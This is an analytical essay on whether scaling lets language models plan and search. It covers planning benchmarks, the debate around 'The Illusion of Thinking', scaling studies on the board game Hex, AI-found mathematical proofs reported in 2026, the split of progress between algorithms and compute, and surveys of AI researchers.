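These results contradict the older view that language models can't plan. When the words were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight areas despite the disguise, so it may have used methods it remembered from training. But in the four areas it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original words.

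Results differ greatly between areas, which the totals don't show. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way route and has to pick up enough tools on the way. This requirement is obvious to a reader, but it makes the rules of thumb in many planners unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which one careless push can make the goal unreachable, Gemini solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

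Blocksworld is an area of this kind. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block and almost no search. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.0 Pro lists the blocks on top of each block it needs, then moves them in order. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as expected from such a routine, whereas the length of a blind search would have grown exponentially. Gemini also maintained its performance on disguised versions of the problem. A high score on Blocksworld is therefore good evidence that a model can find or remember a method that avoids search, but weaker evidence that it can search when no such method exists.

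The models also need far more hardware. The planners solve many tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but they report that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that reasoning models can't scale to larger problems came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles:

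- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row trade places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
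- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld.

On easy puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that size, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it made an error after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be "encountering fundamental barriers" to reasoning that generalizes.

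Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing also has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the Apple team had tested such cases and counted them as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always got it right, though there were only a few trials.

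In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They stood by their main finding because the models had already failed at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, far short of the length limit. Lawsen had conceded that most models failed before nine disks, and suggested that they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain why a model stops early, but not why it makes an illegal move.

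Chance errors accumulating over a long solution don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 98 percent of the time, with the same chance of error on every move, should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 85 percent of the time. The models the Apple team tested did far worse, so their error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

### What the reruns found

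In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time, so that output length would not be a problem. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies worked on the puzzle together, they struggled with four or more disks and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

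The results for River Crossing were very different. With a boat for four, Gemini solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs. This takes nearly 200 crossings but hardly any search, since two pairs can row over, one can row back, and the rest can follow in the same way. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of pieces in a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of how much search it requires. This is also true of the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines every move and the difficulty lies in following it without error.

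Programming tools remove that difficulty. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) had four models write Python programs for the Apple puzzles and ran them. All four solved the Tower of Hanoi at every size tested, up to 13 disks. This is weak evidence of an ability to search, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each color. The three-checker version has only 140 arrangements, which an ordinary program could search almost instantly, so the failure must come from the programs the models wrote or from how the researchers ran and graded them. The River Crossing results are doubtful because the paper reports successes at sizes that have no solution with the original boat.

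*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argued that the collapse shows what models can't do without tools, rather than a limit on their reasoning. The Decoder reports that in the three Pfizer researchers' own experiments, models with tools solved harder puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues replied by comparing their test to an integration exercise, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a good reason to ban tools when testing what a network can work out for itself, but not when testing whether a system with tools can do a job.

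Errors in long solutions could also be fixed without a better model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the current position and asked for one move at a time. They repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

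If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree, the chance that voting with a lead of k picks the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose p is 99.9 percent. Without voting, a million-move solution would almost certainly contain an error. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35 percent chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks can be done reliably without many more votes per move. The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. This suggests that the models the Apple team tested failed because they had to keep track of a long solution, not because moves in bigger puzzles are harder.

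But people had divided the task into single moves and put the solution strategy in every request. The experiment shows that a model can reliably carry out a known plan, not that it can find one. Voting also fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

Reports of collapse have continued with newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often dropped by more than 50 percent beyond a certain puzzle size. They take an abrupt drop as a sign that a model is matching patterns instead of following a procedure. But a sudden drop is weak evidence about how a model reasons, because a model that follows the right procedure and makes an error once in a thousand moves on average would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77 percent of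 the time with eight disks, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (ICML 2026) reports that leading models become less accurate as their reasoning gets longer on tasks where one wrong step ruins the answer. It puts the threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps and recommends handing longer tasks to tools. Corrêa and colleagues tested models that wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, so any such threshold must depend heavily on the task.

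### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained model saves, which none of these studies did. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides. Jones trained many networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo.

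As in AlphaGo, a search program looks ahead using a network's suggested moves and estimates of who is winning, and so chooses a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. The network gradually learns to recognize without searching what previously took a search to find, and the next round of search starts from better suggestions.

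Jones found that using ten times as much computing power in training could cut the computing power needed during play by a factor of about 15, at the same level of skill. A player that needed to examine 1,500 positions per move would need only about 100 after ten times the training. The savings end when the player examines only one position per move. The trade is most attractive for a system that many people will use, because training happens once but search happens on every move.

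The experiments also covered larger boards, and each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by 3^17, or about 129 million. Learned guidance therefore avoided nearly all of the combinatorial explosion, but the computing power needed still grew exponentially. At that rate, a board with ten more rows and columns would need about 280 million times as much. Jones could also predict results on larger boards from results on smaller ones, which is the kind of evidence that most scaling claims lack.

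Hex has exact rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. The Hex figures don't apply to language models, but the mechanism may apply wherever a model can practice on problems with checkable answers.

### Better guidance, more attempts or an outside solver

A model with a checker can also search by making repeated attempts. Suppose it chooses the right step 95 percent of the time and never recovers from a wrong one. On average it needs about three attempts to solve a 20-step problem, 170 for a 100-step problem and 28,500 for a 200-step problem. If more training raises its accuracy to 99 percent per step, the 200-step problem takes only about seven attempts. Extra attempts help when the model is already close to succeeding, but on long problems better guidance helps far more. Shojaee and colleagues found something similar when they gave reasoning models and ordinary models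 equal computing power for repeated attempts. Neither kind solved the hardest puzzles, however much computing power it used.

Making more attempts is scaling in the plainest sense, since only the computing power changes. Better guidance counts as scaling if it comes from more of the same training. Much of the measured improvement doesn't clearly fit either description. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from 20 tasks solved by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5 mostly to training for reasoning, which some people consider a new idea and others a routine improvement. The small transformers learned to search when researchers chose their training examples more carefully, without more data or a larger network.

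A model can also hand the search to an outside program, such as a classical planner or a satisfiability solver. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) explains why this can achieve more than longer reasoning. Within any fixed limit on text, some computations are too long for a model to write out, but a tool can do them in a single call. Solvers and theorem provers can also check a model's answers, which makes repeated attempts more useful.

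Solvers have to search too, and Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 of the 360 planning tasks. A solver also needs an exact description of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues supplied one for every task, but in ordinary work someone has to write the description, and language models are still unreliable at writing them, as their formal descriptions of games showed. Using a solver therefore turns part of the search problem into a knowledge representation problem.

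Adding a solver isn't scaling, because people designed its search method and the model gains it all at once. The solver's successes can still support a claim about current methods if the claim includes tools, as most now do. They aren't evidence that a larger network will learn to search by itself. Testing a model without tools also can't refute a claim about systems that have them.

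## Frontier systems at work, and what caused their success

People already know how to solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, so a model may have learned the solutions from its training text. It can't have learned the solution to an open mathematics problem that way, provided the problem really is open. Blind search won't work on such problems either, because there are far too many possible arguments, but a program such as Lean can check a finished proof. In 2026 AI systems solved many open problems, some of them famous, and these results are the best field evidence on how well current methods search.

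### A counterexample from a routine evaluation

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. If the points are one unit apart along a line, that distance occurs n − 1 times, and in a square grid it occurs nearly 2n times. Erdős found that in a grid with a carefully chosen spacing, the distance occurs slightly more often. He conjectured that no arrangement could improve on this by much, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the count stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

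An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing an infinite family of arrangements in which the count exceeds n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the result came from the company's usual evaluation procedures. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people improved substantially on the result within weeks.

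Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, one of the mathematicians who commented, had told Epoch AI earlier in the year that models had not really succeeded at problems that require creativity. He now called this the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself".

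Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. People who expect a statement to be true spend most of their effort trying to prove it, so the model may have succeeded partly by looking where they hadn't. A clearer case is a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro that settled another Erdős conjecture, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, said that work on the subject since 1935 had always passed from analysis to probability, and that the model's proof did not. He compared the model's approach to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of their taste and habits. Guidance makes search feasible by ruling out options, but in this case it had led the experts to rule out a good approach.

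### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this as 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

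That is a small budget for search. If exploring one line of argument takes 10,000 tokens, the model could explore between 100 and 2,000 of them. A blind search with ten options at each step would use up even 2,000 before finishing the fourth step. The model must therefore have been very good at choosing what to try, which fits the view that recent progress in search comes mostly from better guidance.

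Some of that guidance consisted of other people's techniques. The mathematician Roman Sauer, whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick: replacing one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found the trick in the solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". A model that applies a technique to such different problems has stored it in a usable form. This is better evidence about knowledge representation than correct answers to questions about the technique.

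The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of variables to be labeled and a list of rules, each linking two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. If some choice of labels obeys every rule, a program can find it quickly by picking a label for one variable, working out the labels that follow, and trying another if it reaches a contradiction. But Khot conjectured that, with enough possible labels, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which nearly all the rules can be obeyed together from one in which hardly any can. The proof implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard.

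The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent on the night of the release. She called the code that the proof depends on "alien craziness". It is completely new and built by a bizarre recursive construction. Lean had verified the proof before any person understood it. Mathematicians usually come to believe a proof by understanding it, but here they could know it was correct before working out why.

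Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. Another manuscript in the release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function.

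About 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, and Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

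### Proofs announced in November

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials that take bits as inputs and always have values between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial's value varies substantially from one input to another, then some single bit has an influence on it of at least 1 over a fixed power of the polynomial's degree.

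The conjecture matters for quantum computing because such a polynomial gives the chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes. If the algorithm reads its input T times, the degree is at most 2T. An ordinary computer can then imitate the algorithm in three steps:

1. Find a bit with a noticeable influence on the polynomial and read it.
2. Put its value into the polynomial.
3. Repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant, which gives the answer.

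This works on most inputs, and the number of readings it takes is at most a fixed power of T. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer readings.

Physical Superintelligence, a startup, announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, several weeks after telling Aaronson, the conjecture's co-author, about it. The startup had run its own research harness, the software that organizes a model's work, on an internal Claude model from Anthropic. According to The Quantum Insider, the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives two reasons for believing the proof: Lean has certified it, and human experts have gone through and understood it. Four of those experts have already written an exposition. Aaronson doesn't know how much the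 harness and the model each contributed, so the result can't be credited to a bigger network alone. He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years of work.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. The Lean version is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

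Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP. The determinant and the permanent are two similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Programs can compute the determinant with a modest number of additions and multiplications, but the theorem shows that they cannot do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the work required, with Anthropic's slightly stronger.

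OpenAI followed on 24 November with a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 operations. It had found a method that fast in October, and the November proof showed that no faster one exists. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

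These last two theorems are harder to dismiss as lucky finds than a counterexample is. A program could in principle find a counterexample by chance if it tried many arrangements. But trying many algorithms can't prove that no faster one exists, so the models had to search among arguments instead.

### From "solved" problems to a fair count

A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil made a similar announcement, posting that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists those problems, marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. He called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

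GPT-5 had been useful, since papers that solve an obscure problem are hard to find, but this was evidence about retrieval rather than search among new arguments. Lean wouldn't have caught the mistake because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. For the famous results of 2026, specialists check for novelty. Many people had built careers around the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and would have known of a published proof.

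Even real successes can mislead people about how often a system succeeds. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who keeps a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems, has warned that people report successes much more readily than failures. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major mathematics problems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. The ten solutions alone don't show the system's success rate, which would be far higher if OpenAI had tried twelve problems than if it had tried a thousand.

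For the October release, OpenAI did publish the number of attempts. Its model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on about 9 percent of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of those results are full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000, including the failures.

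Selection can't explain a result like this, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each problem would have produced about four successes in 4,000 attempts instead of 372. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an existence proof, since they show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, however many attempts fail. A success rate of 6 or 9 percent is a limitation for someone who needs a particular problem solved, but it is extraordinary on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

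A fairer count uses problems that the AI companies didn't choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The pace was over sixty times the earlier average. The previous record for a single year was four.

The same analysis tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people found in the past decade. The ranking still favors problems that are easy to state and cite. A vague question, such as how a concept should be defined, seldom gets a name, so it wouldn't appear on the list.

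Counting solved problems also requires a rule for dividing credit between people and machines. Epoch AI, which tracks progress on a published list of 50 open problems, counts one as "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It refused to count a solution whose authors said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the model's. The rule probably understates how useful AI is to mathematicians, but it suits a claim about what AI can do alone.

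### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics has an automatic checker, which most work lacks, and AI has expanded what can be checked in practice by making the checker much easier to use. Lean could always verify a proof, but experts first had to do the slow job of translating it into tiny formal steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this changed. A May 2026 paper from Meta that was supposed to have formalized 26 textbooks was full of errors. In early September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

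A model that can formalize its arguments can use a checker to find its mistakes and try again, and developers can train it on the checker's results. Other subjects may acquire checkers in the same way, particularly those with a precise standard of correctness that is tedious to apply, and software that has to meet an exact specification is a likely case. But getting better at formalizing arguments won't help where nobody can state exactly what makes an answer correct.

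The Unique Games proof lets us compare checked and unchecked work in one document. Lean verified the logic, which had been beyond every human expert. Moshkovitz thought the rest was terrible. She complained that the manuscript was impossible to read without an AI's help, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that it used earlier work without explaining how this got around known impossibility results. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for the properties of one component, it had to assemble them from claims all over the paper.

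This was one expert's first impression, and a poor explanation doesn't prove that the model couldn't write a better one. OpenAI has promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases, and a model under training might have had no reason to write clearly. But training rewards what a program can check, and skill at that didn't automatically produce skill at explaining the proof to a specialist. That makes it risky to assume the results carry over to other work. In METR's November results, models designed no tests of AI systems that its researchers considered useful, which suggests a similar gap outside mathematics.

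There is evidence for some transfer too. A proof checker grades the finished argument, so the model had to learn general research skills for itself, such as judging which approaches were promising, when to abandon one and which distant subject might help. In the interview with Epoch AI, Litt described having a good idea as a bottleneck that the models of early 2026 didn't help with. The proofs later that year show that training can overcome it where a checker exists. Nobody has comparable evidence for subjects where the quality of an idea becomes clear only years later.

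### Dividing progress between scale and algorithms

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, yet their models proved the same theorem on the same day. The cause is therefore probably something both companies have, rather than one company's secret technique. But they share several things: very large networks, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long reasoning and a great deal of computing power. Neither company has published a comparison that changes one of these and keeps the rest fixed.

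Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the earlier progress in language models came from better algorithms and how much from greater computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how much computing power it took to train a model to a given loss at different dates. By a later summary of their figures, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to greater computing power. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, better algorithms account for about 45 percent of the yearly growth in effective computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale.

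In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. They trained small models with and without the important innovations of the period, and could account for less than a factor of ten. Judging by other papers, the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. Together, the known improvements explained less than a 100-fold gain, at least in small models.

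Gundlach's team then trained models of different sizes to compare transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformers' loss fell faster as computing power grew, so their advantage was small at low computing power and very large at the scale of modern training. Allowing for this, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

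When an improvement's advantage grows with scale, its share of the credit depends on whether the improvement or the increase in scale comes first. Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one at a lab's current computing budget, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in budget. At 1,000 times the budget, the new design does what the old one would need 8,000 times the budget to do. If the lab increases its budget first and then changes the design, scale appears to have contributed a factor of 1,000 and the design a factor of 8. If it makes the same two changes in the opposite order, the design appears to have contributed nothing and scale the full factor of 8,000.

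The transformer's success therefore partly supports both sides. People who credit scale are right that the transformer would have been a minor improvement without it. But a lab that kept scaling LSTMs would have needed perhaps thousands of times as much computing power to get the same result, which is more than anyone could have bought.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), from Forethought, discusses what such methods mean for progress when computing power stops growing. It gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient at 100,000 times that scale. A researcher who measures the technique's value at the larger scale will overestimate what new algorithms could achieve with the computing power available when they were discovered.

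Davidson argues that the error is small if companies measure their progress often. In another invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with three times as many, and calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match it. The new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with the 2025 amount of computation. It finds that the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to do as well, a 2.5-fold gain. Most of the apparent gain remains because tripling the computation inflates it only slightly. Gundlach's study covers a much longer period, in which computing power grew enormously, so the effect of scale was much larger.

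All these studies measure training efficiency, mostly as a model's error on text. They don't show how much each factor contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which depended on later stages of training that the studies leave out.

### Was reinforcement learning a new idea?

The most important of those later stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which arrived with the first reasoning models in 2024. People who call it a new idea can cite Demski's point that a model trained on checked answers is no longer limited to what people can write or recognize. Training on more text would not have removed that limit.

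Others reply that the idea was old. AlphaGo had learned from the results of games in 2016, and reinforcement learning had already existed for decades. It now worked because the networks had become good enough. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each training problem and learns only if at least one is correct. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model learns from about 6 percent of the problems, but if one in ten succeeds, it learns from 99.9 percent. So this method, too, works only at scale, after training on text has made the models good enough.

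Both sides are right about the history but disagree about which part of it caused the success. As with the transformer, the old idea achieved little until scale made it useful, and scaling would probably have achieved less without that idea.

Ilya Sutskever, who doesn't count the present reinforcement learning as scaling, said in his interview with Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest in a known recipe and be fairly sure of a return. He thought the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers. Sutskever runs a company that is betting on new ideas, so he has an interest in this view, just as companies with enormous data centers have an interest in the opposite one. The proofs of 2026 don't refute his main complaint, that models generalize much worse than people, because a model could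 prove theorems after far more practice than any mathematician gets and still generalize poorly.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that whether current methods are enough matters less than people think, because new paradigms arrive fairly often. He is answering skeptics who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He lists six landmarks on the way to current models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. The critics Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think the field went wrong with language models, so Alexander asks how soon an advance as big as the transformer might come. The transformer is nine years old, so by Lindy's law the median wait for the next such advance is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010,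 the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within about five.

The calculation assumes that one such advance is enough. If AGI needs two, one after the other, each with a nine-year median, the chance of getting both within three years falls from 25 percent to about 4 percent. The result also depends on what counts as an advance of the right size. If reasoning models qualify, the last one came two years ago, and the median wait for the next is only two years. Still, the argument shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't necessarily mean AGI is decades away. That conclusion requires an estimate of how long new paradigms take.

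Alexander adds that new paradigms have usually allowed scaling to continue after scaling an older method stopped producing gains. While language models keep improving, the large companies have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the models stall, Alexander expects the companies to try the alternatives they already have and progress to resume after a few months. That expectation is the weakest part of the case. Researchers already had alternatives when rule-based translation stalled in the 1960s, yet statistical methods took more than twenty years to replace it. Far more people and computing power are available now, which makes a long gap less likely, but a suitable idea may not exist yet.

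### Which method, and what level?

Alexander's forecast allows for new ideas, so it could come true even if the strong scaling claim is false. How the mathematical results bear on a claim depends on which method the claim names and when its author fixed the list of ingredients.

Someone might have claimed in 2020 that a large enough network trained only to predict text would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has tested that claim, because developers added other kinds of training before they reached the necessary scale, if such a scale exists. The proofs can't confirm it, and anyone who cites them as evidence for it is crediting text prediction with what reinforcement learning contributed.

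Someone who said at the end of 2024 that more of the same training would let reasoning models solve major open problems is in a much better position, and may have been exactly right. The models that produced the proofs recognizably descend from the models of 2024, but they may also include important changes that the companies haven't described. Physical Superintelligence also added a harness, but its importance is unknown.

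The moderate claim allows for routine improvements, so it doesn't depend on that missing information in the same way. In mathematics, a difficult case, scaling and a series of improvements did reach a level that many experts had thought was far off. That success raises the probability that the same combination will work elsewhere, especially in subjects with good checkers. The weak claim, that more scale keeps helping, predicted some improvement but nothing as specific as these theorems, so they support it the least.

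The companies could settle much of the argument about causes with an experiment like the one Davidson describes. They could train one model with 2024 methods and 2026 computing power, and another with 2026 methods and 2024 computing power, then give both the same open problems. If the first did nearly as well as current models and the second did badly, scale would explain most of the success. If both did badly, the success would have required both the newer methods and the greater computing power. Training a frontier model just for this experiment would be very expensive, but companies already run smaller comparisons like it to decide what to build, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

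## Expert surveys, forecasts and changes of mind

Nobody outside the AI companies can run the experiment that would separate the effect of scale from that of new methods, so many people rely on expert opinion. Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in its report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

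### Who answered, and what they rejected

The society invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people did. About 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, with about 55 percent choosing reasoning and 31 percent choosing robots and other AI with a physical body. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning ones, the 76 percent would be about 200 people out of 260, rather than 360 out of 475.

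Respondents could have read "current AI approaches" in several ways. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were just coming out. A respondent who took the phrase to mean ever larger networks trained only on text rejected a claim that few developers now make, while one who included reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools rejected something much closer to what the companies went on to do. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the phrase further, reporting the 76 percent as a verdict on scaling up large language models.

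According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84 percent of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 percent thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic. That answer is hard to compare with later events. For example, a language model that writes a proof for Lean to check combines neural and symbolic techniques, but nobody can say what percentage of the combination is symbolic.

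The respondents doubted scaling more than they doubted the goal. "Unlikely" is a mild word that someone could choose whether they gave scaling a 30 percent or a 3 percent chance.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys, led by Katja Grace, asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. But Sarma and colleagues report that the median answers in the 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. They suggest that full automation of labor also requires companies to adopt the machines, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

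Grace's team also asked about the same milestone in two ways. Some people gave the year by which it would have a 50 percent chance of arriving, and others gave the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years. Such differences in framing can change the estimated date by 10 to 15 years. The median date for tasks moved 13 years closer between the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey, after it. The wording stayed the same, so opinion probably did change, but the date itself is much less reliable than the direction of the change.

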